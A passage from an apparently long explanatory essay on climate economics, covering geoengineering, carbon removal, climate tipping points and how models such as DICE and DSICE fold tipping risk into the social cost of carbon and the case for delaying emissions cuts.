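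Climate warnings tend to come late because temperature lags the carbon concentration, by 10 to 40 years according to Pindyck. Research can give earlier warning, but it has been slow. Between 2007 and 2014, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) widened its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The new range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which the panel narrowed to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

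People can also learn by acting. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even someone who doubts that humans cause warming has a reason to cut emissions, because the climate's response would help settle the question. Raising emissions would be informative too, but harder to undo.

In his 2007 review, Weitzman asked what early signs would show that the ice sheets were about to melt or that warming was heading past 6°C. He also asked what the best possible sensor system would cost, how far ahead of the full effects it would give warning, and what anyone could do in response. If detection is impossible, too expensive or too late, or if no practical response exists, there is almost no option value in waiting and the world should cut emissions drastically at once. Weitzman took this to be Stern's position. He thought it might be right, but he wanted people to find out whether it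 was rather than assume it.

Until they did, he proposed tightening emissions limits steadily for a decade or two while seriously investigating the possible disasters. The world could then "declare all-out war" on emissions if that still looked best. Twenty years from his review is 2027, about thirty years before the deadline his figures implied for holding warming to 3°C. That may be enough time for the cuts to work, but the deadlines for protecting some ice sheets or ecosystems could be earlier, and the world may cross a physical threshold without clear warning.

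### Carbon removal

Weitzman also asked whether emergency measures would be available in time. A richer world might hope to buy two such measures, removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

Carbon removal deals with the cause of warming and would make possible the negative emissions that Pindyck could hardly imagine in 2006, which helps the growth argument. In the model in *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, the world can cut emissions more gradually because it eventually removes about as much carbon dioxide each year as it now emits. At a return of 5.5 percent, Nordhaus's investors would have $727 after fifty years for each tonne they chose not to avoid, so they could pay to remove it if removal cost less than that by then. At 3 percent, they would have only about $219.

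Carbon dioxide removal has a long lead time, however. In *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) take current emissions to be about 40 billion tonnes a year and the present capacity of new removal methods to be zero. A change of one part per million in the atmospheric concentration corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes, so an industry that removed 40 billion tonnes a year would need about 20 years to lower the concentration by 100 parts per million. This estimate assumes that emissions have already stopped and leaves out natural exchange with the oceans and land.

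Removing carbon dioxide from the air cannot bring back a species that died out while the concentration was high, so a tonne removed in 2080 is a poor substitute for a tonne never emitted if the damage happened in 2060. Lemoine et al. (2010), in *The optimal portfolio of emissions abatement and low carbon RD*, note that concern about thresholds, which even a temporary peak in carbon dioxide might cross, could change both how much removal is worth and when to use it.

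### Solar geoengineering

Reflecting sunlight would work much faster. The best-known method is to spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, as the eruption of Pinatubo did in 1991, cooling the planet by about half a degree over the next two years. Hartzmark and Shue cite engineering estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, compared with roughly $1 trillion a year for cutting emissions. Governments could afford that today without waiting to become richer.

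The particles would lower the temperature but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, where it would keep acidifying the oceans. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the particles hide "ecological debt". By their formula, a concentration of 800 parts per million corresponds to about 3.5°C of warming, so if particles were holding the temperature at 2°C, the debt would be 1.5°C.

The reflective particles that aircraft would release to cool the planet fall out of the air within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Weitzman asked whether using particles that decay could make emergency measures reversible. People could quickly end a programme that proved harmful, but stopping would be dangerous if they had come to depend on it. If a war or a political dispute stopped the flights, the warming the particles had masked would return far faster than ordinary climate change. Researchers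 call this a termination shock.

Hartzmark and Shue still found that geoengineering left people better off in their main scenario and under a range of other assumptions. They gave it a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, or about 39 percent over a century of use, and assumed that nobody could restart it. Ending it at 800 parts per million would permanently reduce productivity by 12.5 percent, on top of the damage from renewed warming. These assumptions are fairly pessimistic, and the result supports growing first. The result reverses if termination is very likely and would do substantial damage even at moderate concentrations.

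The benefit comes partly from decades of avoided warming and partly from the chance that cheap clean energy or carbon removal will arrive in the meantime. But geoengineering weakens the incentive to develop those technologies because it lowers carbon prices. In the main scenario, starting the programme reduces research on removal until the concentration reaches 706 parts per million. Even after a breakthrough in removal, people may not be able to stop the programme safely, because removal has to keep up with new emissions as well as draw down old ones.

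The model also keeps the yearly chance of termination constant. But an economic collapse or a major war would make termination more likely, and the heat would then return when people were poorer and least able to deal with it.

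## What a climate tipping point is and how long one takes

The closing dates so far came from an imaginary valley and from targets people chose, such as holding warming to 3°C. Tipping points are the main reason to think that physics sets some closing dates too. *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet* (Lenton, 2025) compares a tipping point to leaning back on a chair. Until you reach the balance point, the chair falls forward when you stop pushing. Beyond it, a small nudge leaves you on the floor, and the chair won't right itself.

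*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) defines tipping points by three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence.

### Feedback, threshold and persistence

Feedback is self-reinforcing when a change causes more of the same change. Such feedback is common, and its effect usually shrinks with each round. In the Arctic, 1°C of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water then absorbs enough sunlight to warm the region by another 0.3 to 0.5°C. If that extra warming has a proportional effect, each round adds less than the last and the total settles between 1.4 and 2°C. The change runs away only if each round is at least as large as the one before.

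*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) leaves Arctic summer sea ice off its list because the loss, though fast, would probably stop if the warming stopped.

Greenland's ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about 7 metres, and much of its surface is high up, where the air is cold. Snowfall replaces the ice that melts or breaks off as icebergs. When the climate warms, more ice melts and the surface sinks. Air is typically about 6°C warmer for each kilometre of descent, so a surface that has sunk 100 metres sits in air about 0.6°C warmer and melts faster. Under mild warming, the ice sheet shrinks until snowfall balances the losses again. Past the threshold, it never reaches that balance, and the surface keeps sinking even if the climate gets no warmer.

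Cooling the climate back to the threshold would not restore Greenland's ice. Once the ice has gone, the bare ground is low and relatively warm, and new snow melts in summer before it can build up. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that ice covers Greenland fully only when the world is less than about 0.3 to 0.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. An existing ice sheet can survive up to about 1.5°C of warming, on their best estimate. At 1°C, then, Greenland could keep its ice sheet but could not fully regrow a lost one. Scientists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

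The other large systems have their own feedbacks. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. As the edge retreats inland, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes more retreat. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks, drawing more salty water behind it. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt and can stall the sinking. The Amazon forest recycles about a third of the rain that falls on its basin, so losing trees leaves less rain for those that remain.

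### The date of commitment and the date of harm

In the valley, seven months passed between the last chance to finish the dam and the flood, but for an ice sheet the gap can be thousands of years. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) therefore places the tipping point where committed change is growing fastest. Committed change is the change that will eventually follow from what has already happened, and it may be much larger than the change people can see so far.

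Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, enough to raise the sea by roughly half a millimetre annually. In a model by Höning and colleagues, once Greenland has lost enough ice to raise the sea by more than 0.4 metres, full regrowth requires greenhouse gases below pre-industrial levels and takes tens of thousands of years. At the recent pace, losing that much ice would take about 800 years. However, Box and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 0.3 metres of sea level rise from Greenland may already be unavoidable, whatever happens to emissions. Someone who judged the time left to act from the ice lost so far would therefore greatly overestimate it.

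The timing condition depends on when a loss becomes unavoidable. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expected warming to reach about 1.5°C in the 2030s even with rapid emissions cuts. If 2036 were the last year in which Greenland's ice could be saved, and consumption per person grew by 2 percent a year, people would be about a fifth richer by then than in 2026. Their descendants might be vastly richer before the last of the ice melted, but they would be too late to save it.

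They could still build sea walls or move inland, and the slow pace would help them. If all 7 metres took 10,000 years, the sea would rise by an average of 7 centimetres a century. If strong warming melted the ice in 1,000 years, the rate would be 70 centimetres a century, which is much harder to live with. It may therefore become too late to save the ice centuries before it becomes too late to protect a particular city, so growth that comes too late for the ice can still help protect the city.

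### Thresholds and timescales

The 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, which combined models, observations and evidence from past climates, is still the best starting point for comparing systems. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) updated several of the thresholds for the Global Tipping Points Report 2025. The table uses the 2022 estimates of how long each change takes and the 2025 thresholds where they exist. Global warming was about 1.4°C in 2025.

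| System | Threshold: best estimate (range) | Time to unfold (range) | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals | 1.2°C (1–1.5°C) | About 10 years | Past the best estimate; mass bleaching in every ocean basin |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.4°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Losing ice; may have passed its threshold |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C), though 1°C may not be safe | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Partial collapse may already be unavoidable |
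| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) | Likelihood of tipping unclear; possible even at current warming |
| Amazon forest | 3.5°C (2–6°C) without deforestation; from 1.5°C with it | 100 years (50–200) | About 17 percent cleared by 2022; severe drought in 2023–24 |

Corals are the most urgent case. The 2022 assessment put their threshold at 1.5°C, slightly above current warming, and the newer estimate puts it slightly below. By April 2025, 84 percent of the world's warm-water corals had experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, in which corals expel the algae that feed them. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, point out that 2024 was hotter than the top of the threshold range, although one hot year is not lasting warming. A reef collapse takes a decade, during which 2 percent annual growth makes people only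 about 22 percent richer.

Corals may fare better than the usual projections. A review by Klein and colleagues found that scientists disproportionately cite the methods that predict the worst losses. In laboratory tests, many Indo-Pacific species showed enough inherited variation to adapt to warming within the limits of the Paris Agreement. But reefs in the sea also face pollution and overfishing, and nobody has shown that whole reefs can adapt in time.

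For West Antarctica, the 2025 report suggests 0.5°C of warming as a precautionary limit, which the world passed long ago. Some modelling suggests that its Amundsen Sea sector may already have tipped, but another study found that it had not. Greenland's threshold is also disputed. In one model that coupled the ice sheet to the atmosphere, there was no single temperature at which the whole ice sheet collapsed, though some of the loss became irreversible once it was large enough.

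The range for the Atlantic circulation is wide because scientists do not know how it will respond to warming. Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed climate models in which the circulation collapsed in three runs of one model at 1.4 to 1.9°C and in two runs of another at 2.2 to 2.5°C, while other models showed only a gradual decline. The IPCC judged a collapse this century unlikely, but also thought that models tended to make the circulation too stable. A collapse could cool northern Europe by 3 to 5°C. The best estimate is that a collapse would take about fifty years, which leaves far less time to adapt than a melting ice sheet does.

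Some of these estimates support the growth argument. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues cited projections that existing policies would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100. The best estimates of the thresholds for the Atlantic circulation and an otherwise intact Amazon are higher than that. If they are right, the deadlines for preventing both fall after this century, when 2 percent growth would have made people more than four times as rich. But relying on these estimates is risky, because each is the middle of a very wide range.

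### Thresholds that move

Pressures other than warming can lower the temperature at which a system tips. In one modelling study, regional dieback of the Amazon began at 3.7 to 4°C of warming without deforestation, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C if 22 to 28 percent of the forest was cleared. Protecting the forest could therefore postpone the date after which dieback can no longer be prevented, even if global emissions fell slowly. Brazil and its neighbours can do this without waiting for the rest of the world or for much higher incomes.

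The Atlantic circulation may also shut down if the climate warms too quickly, even at temperatures that would be safe if reached more slowly. Economic growth that burned more fossil fuel could therefore bring forward the date after which it is too late to prevent tipping, both by adding to the warming and by speeding it up, though growth powered by clean energy would not.

One system can also push another towards its threshold. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation. The 2025 report assessed 20 such links and found that most were destabilising, though a few may be stabilising. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation, for instance, might stabilise part of the Amazon.

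All this makes it hard to predict when a warning will come. A system approaching a threshold gradually often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers have found this sign in western Greenland. They also found it in the Amazon, but the results of later studies were less clear. Abrams and colleagues note that this slowing does not appear when rapid change or a chance event, such as a marine heatwave, causes the tipping. People who wait for a clear signal before paying for protection may therefore never get one.

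### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A slow system can sometimes survive an overshoot, which is a brief crossing of its threshold. An ice sheet takes a long time to sink to the height from which it cannot recover, so its surface never gets that low if the temperature falls back soon enough. Corals have much less time, because a few severe heatwaves in quick succession can kill a reef.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues thought the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might still avoid collapse if warming rose above 1.5°C but fell back below it within a limited time. They could not say how long, but decades seemed likely. The 2025 report calls this reversibility "fleeting" because it ends once the system has finished tipping.

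Overshoot can make a big difference to the timing condition. Suppose warming passes an ice sheet's threshold in 2035 and the ice sheet can stay above it for 50 years without tipping. The closing date is then 2085. If lowering the temperature takes 40 years, including the time to build a carbon removal industry, people need to start paying by 2045. With 2 percent annual growth, they would by then be about 46 percent richer than in 2026. If any overshoot would tip the ice sheet, they would have had to start in 1995.

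The dates are invented, but they show how a temporary overshoot can allow a plan to pay later to succeed, though it may leave little room for delay. A higher temperature peak melts the ice faster, so the ice can tolerate it for less time, and the peak also takes longer to reverse. Norman Steinert, who co-led a review of the subject, said in a summary from the Norwegian research institute CICERO that keeping an overshoot short was arguably even more important than keeping its peak low.

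Returning to 1.5°C would also not be enough in the long run. The review *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) recommends eventually returning to around 1°C to limit the risks. That is cooler than today, so even if people stopped all further warming immediately, they would still need to lower the temperature.

### Whether "tipping point" is a useful idea

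Some climate researchers think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that it now covers things as different as ocean currents, clean energy prices and food waste. The term can mislead even when applied to physical systems, because Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller taught the public to expect tipping points to be sudden, but an ice sheet can pass one and take millennia to melt. Kopp and colleagues would rather describe separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

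They also worry that people mistake political targets for physical thresholds. Governments chose 1.5°C as a goal, and there is no evidence that a physical threshold lies exactly there. If the public expects disaster at 1.5°C and sees none when warming reaches that level, it may trust later warnings less. Believing that 1.5°C is a threshold could also encourage people to give up, or to support risky emergency measures to stay just below it.

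Abrams and colleagues reply with their stricter definition, under which a change without all three properties may be important but is not a tipping point. This rules out gradual warming and the spread of smartphones, and probably Arctic sea ice. They also agree that a single number is often too simple for a threshold. The Amazon's threshold depends on temperature, rainfall, fire and deforestation together, so different combinations can push the forest over it.

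The definition deals well with loose uses of the term, but it still groups ice sheets with electric cars and democratic uprisings, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks these have little in common. This hardly matters for the sequencing objection, which requires only that some losses become unavoidable before people are rich enough to prevent them. Kopp and colleagues accept that ice loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, whatever it is called.

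Their point about the Atlantic circulation is more troublesome. In at least one climate model, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under exactly the same greenhouse gas emissions. If the real ocean behaves like this, researchers will never find a single temperature at which the circulation tips, and there is no definite date by which descendants would have to be rich enough to prevent its collapse. The stricter definition allows for chance events that tip a system, but it doesn't give such a date either.

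A planner would then have to work with a yearly risk. Suppose the circulation had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year above a certain temperature. A generation that waited 30 years to grow richer before cooling the climate would face a 26 percent chance of collapse in the meantime. At 2 percent annual growth, it would become about 1.8 times as rich. Whether the wait was worthwhile would depend on how bad the collapse was and how much of the damage the extra money could repair.

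## How tipping points change the estimated cost of carbon emissions

Economists usually model tipping as a risk that rises with temperature, because nobody knows exactly where a climate threshold lies. They use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If that harm is $50, avoiding a tonne is worthwhile whenever it costs less than $50. A tipping point raises the social cost of carbon if the extra tonne makes tipping more likely.

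### From an unknown threshold to a price per tonne

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, assume that a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the current temperature and 7.8°C of warming. At 1.4°C, a further 0.1°C has a 1.6 percent chance of crossing it, because 0.1 is 1.6 percent of the remaining 6.4 degrees. If the threshold isn't crossed, people learn that 1.5°C is safe. Only new warming carries a risk of tipping, so the risk ends when the temperature stops rising.

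In other models, the risk continues for as long as the world stays warm. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, gives a formula for it:

yearly chance of tipping = 1 − e^(−λ(T − T₀))

Here T is the current warming, T₀ is the warming below which the system cannot tip, and λ sets how fast the risk rises with warming above T₀. With T₀ at 1°C and λ at 0.00188, a value economists have used for the Greenland ice sheet, the chance of tipping at 3°C of warming is 0.38 percent a year, or about 31 percent over a century. Descendants can lower this risk by cooling the planet if the ice sheet has not already tipped.

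In both kinds of model, an extra tonne costs

ordinary damage + (added chance of tipping × value lost if the system tips).

Suppose crossing a tipping point would cost $100 trillion in present value, a little less than a year of world output. On the IPCC's best estimate, a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.00045°C. Under Lemoine and Traeger's assumption, that warming raises the chance of crossing the threshold by 0.007 percentage points. The expected loss is $7 billion, or $7 per tonne.

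The value lost is much harder to estimate than this example suggests, because it depends on what people do after the system tips. Lemoine and Traeger therefore work backwards. They find the best policy for a world where every threshold has been crossed, then for a world where one threshold is still ahead, and so on back to the present.

### Why the estimate can fall after tipping

Once a system has tipped, another tonne cannot tip it again, so the second part of the cost disappears. In the example, the social cost of carbon falls by $7. Cai reports that in DSICE, a version of Nordhaus's DICE model with random shocks, the drop is large and immediate, even when most of the damage is still to come. The cost falls only because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the tipping, just as nothing the valley's council spends on the dam in November can stop the flood in May.

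Tipping can also raise the estimate. If it makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, every later tonne does more harm. Tipping one system may also make another more likely to tip. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) describes a simulated future in which the Greenland ice sheet tips first, making a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely. The social cost of carbon jumps because that collapse is the most damaging event in the model, then falls sharply once the circulation has tipped as well.

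### How slow tipping loses its weight

Suppose tipping permanently lowers consumption by 5 percent. As in Weitzman's trade, the present value of the loss depends on r − g. If r − g is 2 percent, a loss that starts at once is worth 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5 years of today's consumption. A loss that starts after 50 years is worth 0.9 years, and one that starts after 500 years is worth about 0.0001 years, or roughly an hour.

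Growth discounting can produce this result without pure time preference (δ). Since r − g = δ + (η − 1)g, a planner who sets δ to 0 and η to 2 and expects 2 percent growth gets an r − g of 2 percent. The table compares this planner with Stern and Nordhaus.

| Values | Loss starts at once | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (r − g = 0.1%) | 50 years of consumption | 48 years | 30 years |
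| Growth discounting alone (2%) | 2.5 years | 11 months | 1 hour |
| Nordhaus (3.5%) | 1.4 years | 3 months | 1 second |

Except under Stern's values, a permanent loss that takes centuries to arrive has almost no effect on what people should do now. But the figure of one hour in the middle row is based on growth of 2 percent a year continuing for 500 years, which would make people about 20,000 times as rich as they are today.

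Uncertainty restores some of tipping's effect on the estimated cost of carbon. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), the effective discount rate for random tipping is much lower than the rate for predictable climate damage. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of a bad outcome, so people who dislike risk will accept a lower return on it, as they do on insurance. Freeman and Groom used similar reasoning to propose a low discount rate for social insurance projects.

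### Five tipping points at different speeds

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek added five tipping points to the DSICE model. They took the probability of each one and the links between them from an earlier survey of experts. They based the speed at which each one unfolds on physical research, but had to choose the damages it causes largely by judgement because hardly any estimates existed.

The table gives their main assumptions. The last column adds a simple calculation of what each loss is worth at the moment of tipping, assuming the loss builds up evenly and r − g is 2 percent.

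| System | Yearly chance per degree above 1°C | Time to unfold | Final loss of GDP | Value at the moment of tipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 0.063% | 50 years | 15% | 4.7 years of consumption |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.188% | 1,500 years | 10% | 0.2 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.104% | 500 years | 5% | 0.25 years |
| Amazon forest | 0.163% | 50 years | 5% | 1.6 years |
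| More persistent El Niño | 0.053% | 50 years | 10% | 3.2 years |

Greenland is the most likely of the five to tip and has one of the larger final losses, but it makes up only about 4 percent of the total when each chance is multiplied by the value beside it. When Cai, Lenton and Lontzek let the speed of its melting depend on temperature, the social cost of carbon changed by only $2, because most of the damage was "discounted away anyway".

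Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion in *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet* (2019). He built a simple model of the melting ice, which researchers can fit to the results of detailed ice sheet models, and joined it to DICE. Cai notes that the loss of the ice sheet added little to the social cost of carbon. The increase was small because the model discounts for growth, so 7 metres of sea level rise over thousands of years counts as a very small cost today, not because Nordhaus dismissed the physical danger.

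Greenland matters more as a possible trigger for a faster system. Even so, adding all the links between the five systems raised the social cost of carbon only from $109 to $116. Some of the links reduce risk, and Cai, Lenton and Lontzek deliberately estimated the links cautiously. The Ecologist's *Cascading climate tipping points 'likely'* reports similar findings from a study led by Jakob Deutloff, in which tipping in the Amazon and the permafrost need not set off other tipping points.

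### Why estimates range from double to eightfold

The three tipping points in Lemoine and Traeger's model are less specific. After the first, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes 5°C of warming instead of 3°C. The second halves the rate at which carbon leaves the air, and the third makes damage rise with the cube of the temperature instead of the square. In their 2014 draft, these risks raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 a tonne.

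The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also found that the tax nearly doubled, and that peak warming under the best policy fell by about 1°C. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), which included only one possible tipping point, found a fall of at most 0.5°C.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, also found that adding a tipping point roughly doubled the estimate. In their version of DSICE, where economic growth was also uncertain, it rose from $61 to $125 per tonne of carbon (about $17 to $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Harsher but still plausible assumptions about tipping gave $97 per tonne of carbon dioxide. None of these estimates required catastrophic losses.

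The model with five tipping points gave a much larger increase, from $15 to $116. Most of the difference comes from growth discounting. In DICE, η determines both growth discounting and how much people dislike risk. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek separated the two, assuming more aversion to risk but also cutting the η used for growth discounting from 1.45 to about 0.67. With a δ of 1.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, r falls from 4.4 percent to about 2.8 percent.

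This change raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $36 a tonne before they added any tipping points. With DICE's original values, the five tipping points raised it from $15 to $28, close to Lemoine and Traeger's doubling. The same tipping points therefore add $13 under DICE's growth discounting and $80 under weaker growth discounting. Greater aversion to risk accounts for only $12 of the final $116.

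Cai, Lenton and Lontzek defend their parameter values with evidence from financial markets, where investors pay a lot to avoid risk but seem fairly willing to let their consumption vary over time. But their η of 0.67 is even lower than the value of 1 that Dasgupta thought showed too little concern for inequality. Stern's complaint about market evidence applies here too. The eightfold increase is best read as the effect of tipping points on the estimate of someone who already discounts little for growth.

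### Eight tipping points in one model

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues tried to combine the scattered estimates. They found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points but judged that only 21 had a sound physical basis. From these they rebuilt models of eight tipping points in one integrated assessment model, which estimates damage country by country, and ran it 10,000 times. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon about 25 percent, from $52 to $65.

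More than half of the increase came from methane escaping from frozen undersea deposits, which Dietz and colleagues describe as perhaps the most uncertain part of the model. Without it, the increase would be about 11 percent. Thawing permafrost added 8.4 percent, West Antarctica 2.9 percent and Greenland 1.8 percent, which is close to Nordhaus's estimate.

The dieback of the Amazon added only 0.1 percent to the estimated cost of carbon emissions. The study that Dietz and colleagues copied for this part of their model counted the carbon that a dying forest would release, equal to about five years of fossil fuel and industrial emissions, but not the loss of the forest itself. The forest therefore has value in the model only as a store of carbon, which is a problem for anyone using the model to test premise 3.

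Dietz and colleagues found that a weaker Atlantic circulation reduced the social cost of carbon by 1.4 percent, because it slowed harmful warming in some countries. They counted only the effect on temperature, leaving out changes in rainfall, winds and marine life. In their model with five tipping points, Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assumed that a collapse of the same circulation would cost 15 percent of GDP. They reached that figure by lowering older suggestions of a 25 to 30 percent loss so that the combined loss from all five tipping points would not be excessive. Neither figure is very secure. The circulation is the most important of the five tipping points in the table above, so a good estimate of how its collapse would affect farming could change the results more than further work on Greenland.

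Dietz and colleagues varied the emissions scenarios, the damage assumptions and the values of δ and η together. Tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 43 percent on average, but at least doubled it in roughly 10 percent of the runs.

Raising η alone to 2 brought the average increase to 58 percent but left the median at 22 percent, so a few very bad runs produced most of the change. In this model η again controls both growth discounting and risk aversion, so Dasgupta's suggestion that a high η could favour either delay or faster action applies to tipping points too.

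### The dispute over 1.4 percent

Dietz and colleagues also estimated that tipping points would reduce consumption by about 1 percent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6°C. The Earth was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) found it inconceivable that losing major parts of today's climate system could reduce consumption so little.

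Keen and colleagues also criticized an extra test in which Dietz and colleagues included harm to health and nature. The formula for that harm came from an older model, which set the whole curve by assuming a loss of 2 percent at 2.5°C of warming. According to Keen and colleagues, the 2 percent was what governments spent on the environment in the mid-1990s, when warming was only 0.5°C. If the curve were set by a 2 percent loss at 0.5°C instead, the damage would become catastrophic at about 3.5°C. They also objected to the estimate that losing the Atlantic circulation would help the world economy, since other research predicts a disastrous fall in food production.

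In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4 percent covers only what tipping points add to the other, much larger damage from warming. Most of their analysis did not use the disputed formula. Moving the 2 percent to 0.5°C would make sense only if all American environmental spending in the 1990s had been directed at climate change. They agreed that their figures were probably a lower bound, because the research they combined omits some tipping points, some links between them and many kinds of harm.

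The reply deals well with the disputed formula but is less convincing about the 1.4 percent, which seems very low even as an addition to other damage. Part of the explanation is that the model runs behind the figure stop in 2200, long before the ice sheets would finish melting. The figure therefore describes the early stages of tipping in a very hot world and is a poor guide to what people would eventually lose.

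The estimated social cost of carbon also depends heavily on whether warming lowers output in a given year or slows economic growth. Dietz and colleagues assumed an even mix of the two. If all the damage fell on growth, the social cost of carbon would be nearly 100 times higher, and tipping points would add 87 percent to it. They did not think the latest evidence supported that extreme.

### What waiting costs

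In DSICE and in Lemoine and Traeger's model, a system that has tipped stays tipped, even if the world later cools. Premise 4 is therefore false for such a system in both models, which estimate how much this should matter to people today. A system such as an ice sheet might survive a brief overshoot, but neither model allows for this, so both exaggerate the urgency in this respect.

In the 2016 version of their study, Lemoine and Traeger estimate that tipping points increase the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent. In the 2014 draft, waiting until 2050 cost $1.9 trillion, or between 2 and 3 percent of a year's world output at the time, assuming governments would change course as soon as anything tipped. The cost rose to $2.7 trillion if governments kept to a moderate policy for the rest of the century unless something tipped, and to $3.9 trillion if they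 also failed to respond to the first tipping point.

Tipping points are thus a reason to act earlier, though under DICE's discounting a growing world could afford the cost of delay. That reason is much stronger if the systems tip quickly or set each other off, or if the discount for future people being richer is smaller. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, who used lower discounting, recommended ending emissions by 2050, which in their model cut the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 from 46 percent to 11 percent. The model allowed the world to go from avoiding 18 percent of its emissions to 56 percent almost overnight, so the real lead time would be longer.

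Cai, Judd and Lontzek simulated futures with uncertain economic growth. In about 3 percent of them, the world had stopped all its emissions by 2100, but the social cost of carbon was still higher than the cost of stopping them. People in those futures would want to remove carbon from the air, but the technology might take decades to develop. Cai, Judd and Lontzek argue that governments should value research on carbon removal now for what it would be worth in the futures that need it, not in an average future.

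In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose a policy when nobody knows which model is right. They assembled 100 models from published parts and found the best policy for each. They then calculated the regret from following each policy if one of the other models were right, meaning how much worse off people would be than under the best policy for that model.

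The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ended carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average wellbeing, treating all 100 models as equally likely, ended them nearly thirty years later. A single extreme model can determine the result of a worst-case test, but Rennels and colleagues found almost the same emissions path to 2050 when they minimised average regret instead.

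Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. In those models, people who waited to become richer before cutting emissions would end up poorer than they expected because they had waited.

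## Whether descendants will be richer

In most of the models described so far, future people are bound to be richer, because the modeller enters a growth rate and climate damage takes only a share of the resulting output. Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) shows how little that share can matter. He applied the damage formula from DICE, which Nordhaus had not designed for extreme heat, to a world 10°C warmer in two centuries. Output would be 19 percent lower, so people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had averaged 1.9 percent a year instead of 2.

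Premise 1 holds in such a model whatever happens to the climate. In reality, it could fail if a catastrophe ruined people who would otherwise have been rich, or if warming slowed growth year after year.

### Insurance against ruin

In his 2007 review, Weitzman accepted that descendants could use extra savings to cope with mild warming, for example by buying air conditioning and building sea walls. He worried more about the small chance of a catastrophe "difficult to compensate by ordinary savings", and thought people should see climate spending mainly as insurance against it.

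A small chance that descendants will be much poorer than people today can cancel a century of growth discounting, even if they will almost certainly be richer. Households insure their homes for a similar reason. They don't expect a fire, but money would be worth far more to them after one. Suppose people a century from now have a 99 percent chance of being 7.2 times as rich as people today and a 1 percent chance of having only a tenth as much. With η = 2 and δ = 0, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/52 of a unit today in the first case and 100 units in the second. Weighted by probability, these values are about 0.02 and 1, so the expected value of the extra unit is slightly more than that of one today.

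The result depends heavily on η, as Dasgupta had suggested. With η = 1, the same chance of ruin raises the value of the extra unit only from 0.14 to 0.24.

Savings work as insurance only if they hold their value when people need them. Factories and bank balances may be worth little after a collapse, so saving more is a poor substitute for making the collapse less likely.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) turned this idea into a mathematical result he called the dismal theorem. It concerns the present value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, which the Ramsey rule is meant to provide.

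If growth is uncertain but follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the rule gains one term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η²s²

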